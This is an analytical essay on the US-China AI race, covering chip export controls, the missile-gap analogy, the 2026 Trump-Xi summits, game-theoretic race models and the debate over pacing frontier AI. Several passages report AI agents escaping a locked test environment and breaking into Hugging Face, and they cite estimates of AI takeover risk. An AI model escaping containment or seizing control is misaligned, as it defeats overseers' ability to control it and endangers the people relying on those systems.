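Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. AI meets the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own hospital software can also find them in another country's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so the two sides may disagree widely about who is stronger.

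The dispute over chips has followed these steps fairly closely. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools, partly to keep them from China's armed forces. Chan says that these rules, together with earlier ones against Huawei, shocked the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. American officials can now point to China's huge chip programme as a reason for tighter controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect" and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. But the controls don't fully explain China's chip programme, since China had already set out in 2014 to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030.

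Whether talk alone can start such a process depends on what each side stands to gain. If hurrying is the better choice whatever the other country does, a government will hurry regardless of its rival's plans, and talk makes no difference. Suppose instead that each country gets 10 if both are careful, 8 if it alone hurries, 4 if both hurry, and 0 if it is careful while the other hurries. If *p* is the chance that the other country will be careful, being careful is worth 10*p* and hurrying is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so being careful is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds.

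If the United States and China each see an 80% chance that the other will be careful, both will be careful, because care is then worth 8 and hurrying 7.2. Now suppose lobbyists persuade the United States that the chance is only 50%. Care is then worth 5 and hurrying 6, so the United States hurries. China sees this and hurries too. The lobbyists' claim was false when they made it, but China's response makes it look as if they were right.

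*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) discusses the dangers of race rhetoric, including cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes an essay collection from Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project in which contributors argue that the race framing is powerful more because it is self-fulfilling than because it is accurate.

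There is only a little direct evidence for this. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan for winning the race. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told one meeting that the plan's opening line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If this happened widely, the plan weakened the people in Beijing whom Americans should want to succeed.

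A serious objection is that the security dilemma describes states that mainly want to be safe. If China's leaders wanted to dominate their neighbours whatever the United States did, American restraint wouldn't calm them and might encourage them. A government can make a bad mistake by treating a fearful rival as an aggressive one, or the reverse, so it has to keep checking what its rival is doing.

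### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a race before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a warhead to another continent. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within two or three years of fielding their first. Senators and newspaper columnists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used it against the Republicans in the 1960 election. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

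President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap because of photographs from spy planes, but he couldn't discuss them in public. From August 1960, satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now put the true figure at about four. The United States had been ahead all along, and in October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that it had dozens of intercontinental missiles and six submarines carrying another 96.

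Kennedy had already sped up the building of missiles and submarines that spring, and the programme didn't shrink when the reason for it disappeared. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did it partly because he had so few that could reach America from Soviet soil. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, so the race Americans had imagined in 1957 was real by then.

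He and Heeks quote critics who think Americans have a habit of overestimating rivals, having believed in a fictional "bomber gap" a few years before. But American agencies have also underestimated them. The first Soviet atomic bomb came in 1949, several years earlier than the agencies expected.

The missile gap is an imperfect guide to AI for another reason. Nobody doubted that the Soviets wanted missiles, and the mistake was about how many they had. With AI, outsiders can download and test many of the best Chinese models, so their abilities are fairly well known. China's intentions are less clear, and satellites can't photograph them. A large pool of chips in a few secret data centres would be easier to find, and it would be better for intelligence agencies to look for one than to assume it exists.

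### Beijing's answer to Amodei

In September 2026 Beijing had a chance to respond to an American proposal to slow down, though it came from a company executive. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called for a global slowdown and said it would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips.

*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest. The state-run Global Times was blunter and called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a second Global Times report, in which the technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained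 that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

Beijing had reason to be suspicious. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to compute. A Chinese official could easily read the plan as an offer to stay in second place permanently. Rejecting such an offer is different from rejecting a slowdown on equal terms, so we can't tell from this episode how China would answer a fairer offer. It does suggest that chips would come up immediately in any negotiation.

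### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced that they had agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI incidents and to call the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that formal talks were due by November. These details came from the American side, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Beijing did not immediately comment on them. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

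Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

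AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the most specific result of the talks. According to Bessent, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's account, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke describes it, is the more general one that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The exact wording would matter a great deal, because even a person who approves a hundred targets a minute is involved in the decision.

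### Whether China would slow down if others did

In both Washington and Shenzhen, President Xi asked for safeguards and President Trump resisted them. This counts against the claim that the United States would gladly slow down if China did, but it isn't strong evidence that China would slow down. The country that is behind gains when the leader stops, so Xi would have reason to praise restraint even if he didn't intend to practise it. Because Trump rejected global rules, Xi never had to say which Chinese projects he would give up.

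Beijing would be more convincing if it gave up an advantage, such as by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres or delaying a Chinese model that had failed a safety test. The United States could learn a lot by offering to slow down if China took steps like these. So far the American government hasn't offered to slow down on any terms, so nobody has seen how China would respond.

China's position gives some grounds for hope. Its planners haven't committed to AGI, its government dislikes anything it can't control, and it could make its companies obey an agreement. Also, if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have fewer new ideas to copy and fewer better models to distil.

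There would still be a temptation to cheat. With a gap of four to nine months, a Chinese lab that kept up its present pace while American labs paused could catch up in less than a year. Chinese leaders might also decide that an American offer was a trick, just as many Americans would suspect a Chinese one.

Whether China would accept an agreement to limit AI would depend largely on what it covered. Beijing could be fairly easy to persuade to limit superintelligence, which its own plans barely mention. It could still refuse outright to limit AI in weapons, which is a priority for its armed forces, or chipmaking, since that would leave China dependent on the United States, which cut off its supply of advanced chips in 2022.

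## Whether a lead is a reason to go faster

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said of AI development, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Even if he is right about China, it doesn't follow that the United States has to go as fast as it can. The gap between two countries can stay the same at different speeds, just as two cars can stay 100 metres apart at 40 kilometres an hour or at 90.

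A country can keep its lead by going faster, guarding its work against theft and copying, slowing its rival, or agreeing with its rival that both will slow down. Only going faster leaves less time to test each new model. When American companies got better at blocking distillation, for example, they helped delay Z.ai's next flagship without improving any American model.

In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, the consultancy American Global Strategies favors speed. It argues that attempts to slow China will probably backfire, and that the country that innovates and spreads its AI fastest will win. That would be a good reason to go faster if doing so had no drawbacks.

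### Paying for speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing disaster.

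A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds a rival winning. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's ability, that the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.3, and that *e* is 0.5 for both.

- If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win with a level just under 0.5. Winning is then worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The follower will cut its precautions, and the leader will have to cut its own to stay ahead.
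- If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower can win only with a level below 0.3. Winning is then worth less than 0.3, and letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower has no reason to try.

The leader can therefore choose a level of 0.6 and still win, but no higher. In general, its safety level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| How much each team minds losing (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
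|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

A bigger lead makes the leader safer, but caring more about winning offsets that gain. If the lead doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and *e* also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster stays at 40%.

Some American officials talk as if *e* were close to 1. According to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and nothing else would matter if China pulled away. If both governments really thought this way, even a fairly large lead would leave little room for caution.

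The leader cuts its precautions only when the follower would otherwise overtake it, so the follower's fear of losing matters as much as the leader's. American companies could therefore be more careful if China had less to fear from an American victory. A plan to use AI to undermine China's government from within, as Amodei has proposed for autocracies, would have the opposite effect.

It also matters where a lead comes from. In the model, Δ is a difference in ability, which a team can't increase by taking risks. A country that gets ahead with better researchers or more chips can use some of its lead for testing, but one that got ahead by skipping tests would lose that part of its lead if it went back and ran them.

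Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. They draw each team's ability at random from a range that starts at 0, and a wider range makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking. With two teams, an *e* of 1 and a range from 0 to 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if no team knows any team's ability, even its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own ability, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. With five teams that all know each other's ability, the chance is 67%.

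This may be a reason to stop measuring the gap between American and Chinese models, but secrecy would also make it harder for the two countries to trust each other enough to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Information about a rival's safety is also different from information about its ability, because a Chinese lab that could see an American lab taking precautions would have less reason to drop its own.

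The model covers a single race for an AI so powerful that coming second is worth little. If lasting dominance is unlikely, a rival's success does less harm, so *e* should be lower than Bessent's remarks suggest.

### Rivals in the same country

Anthropic argued in May that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without proper testing. Governments may also be reluctant to make safety rules, for fear of falling behind. This fits the model, in which a smaller Δ means less safety. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals published on the blog Noahpinion, similarly recommends extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks.

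But Δ is the gap between the two best teams, even if both are in the same country. OpenAI's closest rivals are in the United States, and an eight-month lead over Moonshot doesn't give OpenAI eight months for testing if Anthropic is only a few weeks behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as one between labs. Fortune (2026) reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less careful competitors. A national lead therefore provides time for safety only if the leading country's companies can agree to use it that way, or their government can require them to.

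Events in 2026 gave Anthropic's claim mixed support. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United States' lead over China at the time had not prevented the accident. OpenAI then paused training, and later cancelled a release, even though Kimi K3 had just narrowed that lead. The frightening accident seems to have encouraged more caution than the size of the lead did.

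The American government hasn't used its lead to be more cautious either. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Anthropic could reply that a lead of four to nine months is too short for anyone to relax, but that 12 to 24 months would be long enough. That may be true, but a president who sees safety rules as a threat to a small lead could also see them as a threat to a larger one.

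### How a leader pulls its followers along

Going faster may also make rivals go faster, because followers copy the leader. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that restraint in the United States would slow China too, because there would be less to distil or steal.

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how this could work. Let American AI now advance at a speed of 1, and measure the gap in months of progress at that speed. Suppose China advances at 0.4 through its own efforts, plus 0.075 for each month it is behind, because a country that is further behind has more to copy. The gap stops changing when both countries move at the same speed. If the American speed is *v* and the gap is *g*, that happens when

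0.4 + 0.075*g* = *v*

At the current speed of 1, the gap settles at 8 months. If the United States slows to 0.7, the gap gradually shrinks to 4 months and stays there, because China also ends up moving at 0.7. After a year, the gap is still about 5.6 months.

If the United States instead speeds up to 1.3, the gap grows to 12 months of progress at the old speed. But China also moves at 1.3, so it reaches each American milestone about nine months later, compared with eight before. The United States extends its lead by roughly five weeks, and AI advances 30% faster in both countries.

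The other ways of keeping a lead can make up for lower speed. Better security would reduce the 0.075, since there would be less to copy, and chip controls or an agreement would reduce the 0.4.

| What the United States does | US speed | China's own pace | China's gain per month behind | Gap in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as now | 1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 8 months |
| Speeds up | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 12 months |
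| Slows down alone | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 4 months |
| Slows down and improves security | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 6 months |
| Also tightens chip controls | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 8 months |
| Slows down by agreement with China | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 8 months |

If American progress stopped altogether while China carried on, China would catch up in about a year, even though it would have less and less to copy. Bessent's objection is therefore much stronger against a pause by the United States alone than against a slower pace.

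These results depend heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. With the numbers above, copying accounts for 60% of China's speed when the gap is 8 months. If it accounted for only 20%, China's pace without copying would be 0.8, and the United States would eventually lose its lead at a speed of 0.7. Even then, China would need more than three and a half years to catch up.

Nobody knows how much of Chinese labs' progress depends on American models. The newsletter essay *America First* points out a tension between two common claims: that Chinese labs advance by borrowing from American models, and that they would overtake American labs if American models improved more slowly. Its author admits to speculating and would like someone to measure the dependence for each foreign release. Moonshot expects that it would release major models less often without American chips, which suggests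 that China depends on the United States a good deal, but for chips rather than ideas.

### The dispute over pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, without stopping it. It became a public issue in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports their complaint that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They were not asking anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

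Some signatories wanted only a mild slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who wanted to temporarily limit progress to a rate still much faster than today's. Ball and others feared that AI would soon do nearly all AI research itself, and that progress would then become too fast for anyone to control.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

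He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to do this at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments, since some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

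Amodei had thought that earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now argued that spending an extra year or two on making AI reliably follow its makers' intentions could greatly reduce the risk. But in Bauschard's summary, he also held that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead.

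Amodei hopes for a delay of one or two years, but he would accept one no longer than the American lead, which is roughly four to nine months. Unless the lead grows or China slows down too, that limit rules out most of what he thinks would make AI safe.

The limit may be too strict, though, because it assumes that China would keep advancing at full speed whatever the United States did. In the first version of the toy model, where China copies a lot, an American slowdown to 0.7 would stretch two years' worth of progress over about 34 months. This ten-month delay is longer than the original eight-month lead, yet the United States would still be about four months ahead. The time available therefore depends on how much China slows when the United States does, as well as on how far behind China is.

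Critics attacked the plan from both sides. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump against it. The plan would be a gift to China if the United States slowed by more than its lead and China didn't slow at all, but Amodei's limit was meant to prevent that. A more practical objection is that the government would have to help. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) note that Trump had shown no interest, that the companies hadn't agreed on what pacing would mean, and that some people thought he could use antitrust law to stop them coordinating.

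In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the companies' race for customers and investors is dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it. An agreement that keeps everyone in their current position suits whoever is ahead. Amodei's plan would also have helped preserve America's position, which is partly why Beijing rejected it.

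Others wanted to stop at once. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to keep their companies' promises to halt development if AI became too dangerous. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought AI had become so dangerous that a lab had good reason to stop even if its rivals carried on, and that stopping would make it easier for them to stop too. He therefore argued that the labs weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by carrying on whatever the others do. Mowshowitz, who quotes Irving, wasn't convinced but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

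At the end of November, Amodei rejected a pause again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because AI's benefits are so great. He also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's own strategy. He believes a leading company can raise safety standards throughout the industry, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A country that wants to lead so that it can make AI safer faces the same problem.

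In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress. He thinks this is far more time than the American lead could provide, so China would probably have to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

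Even that last resort is slower than going as fast as possible. Lifland and Amodei disagree about pausing, but both would use the lead to make time for safety. Bessent wants to keep safety measures from reducing the lead, which is hard to defend unless the United States needs every month of it for something else.

### How many months safety would cost

Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead very little. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. He puts America's advantage in compute at tenfold, so a 2% reduction would leave it at 9.8 times. If the rules instead made American AI advance 2% more slowly, the country would lose about a week a year.

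Pacing uses up more of a lead, and how much depends on what a rule delays. Amodei's November essay includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay full automation by about two months for AI research and by about three and a half to five months for nearly all white-collar work. If China didn't slow down at all, the longer delay could use up most of the American lead, or all of it if the lead is at the low end of the estimates.

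Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland's group expects that maintaining it while AI automates AI research would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a big training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, much less than the length of the postponement suggests, because researchers could carry on with their other work.

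The AI Futures Project has also illustrated how the United States might use its lead to reduce risk. In its hypothetical example, going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and limits based on outside risk assessments could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Someone who accepted similar numbers could support one country limiting its own pace and still consider that nowhere near enough.

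Slowing down might shrink a lead less than expected. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A lab that moved more steadily might lose less time to accidents. It would also have more time to protect its models from theft, which could let a rival erase much of the lead overnight.

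Parrack's main argument is that the American advantage over China lies more in compute than in a research lead of a few months. He puts the compute advantage at nine to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' AI were equally capable. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

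This is a good answer to the fear that any slowdown would put China permanently in front, because a country with so much spare compute could speed up again. It is less reassuring if China pools its compute and American companies don't. If four American companies shared their country's compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's compute. The advantage would also shrink if chip controls failed. So a government that plans to rely on its compute advantage has to protect it, but it doesn't have to keep every lab running at full speed.

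### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a government that cares only about its own country would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, so the paper's assumptions deserve a close look.

In their model, a leader and a follower each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses takes no such risk and can still win, so a pause is closer to slow, very careful development than to a permanent ban.

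If the winner takes everything, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a loss of control costs both countries *C*. A *C* of 2 means that losing control is twice as far below a safe defeat as victory is above it. Depending on *C* and the size of the lead, the countries end up in one of four situations:

- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears losing control.
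- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the follower races to catch up.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

When there is little doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these values of *C* for each situation:

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
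|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A big lead helps if both governments think that losing control would be terrible. With a *C* of 5, two equal countries have to trust each other before they will pause, but a clear leader and its follower will both pause without trust. A big lead does harm if the governments are only moderately worried. With a *C* of 2, equal countries could agree to pause, but a follower that was far behind would race anyway.

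Smaller stakes also make a pause easier. If coming second were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, two equal countries could agree to pause at a *C* of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because neither side can be as sure that racing would bring victory. So people who exaggerate what the winner would gain make a pause harder to reach, even if they want one.

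Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and several countries' safety institutes. This is weak evidence about the two governments that matter most, since a country can set up an institute and still race. The model also leaves out the choice that most of the 2026 dispute was about, carrying on with more safety than before. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding it, but expect it to be the best choice only in very specific circumstances.

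Their 15% is a guess based on surveys of researchers, and they assume a pause removes the risk completely. If it removed only half, a pause would be worth less and *C* would have to be higher to justify one. They also treat the race as a single decision, but a government could pause for three months, see what its rival did and then decide again.

Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away implies a *C* close to 0, because it treats losing to China as about as bad as losing control of AI. At that value, a leader whose rival was racing would pause only if its chance of winning was about 95% with both countries racing. If Bessent thought losing control would be much worse than coming second, pausing could be the better choice under the same equations with a far smaller lead.
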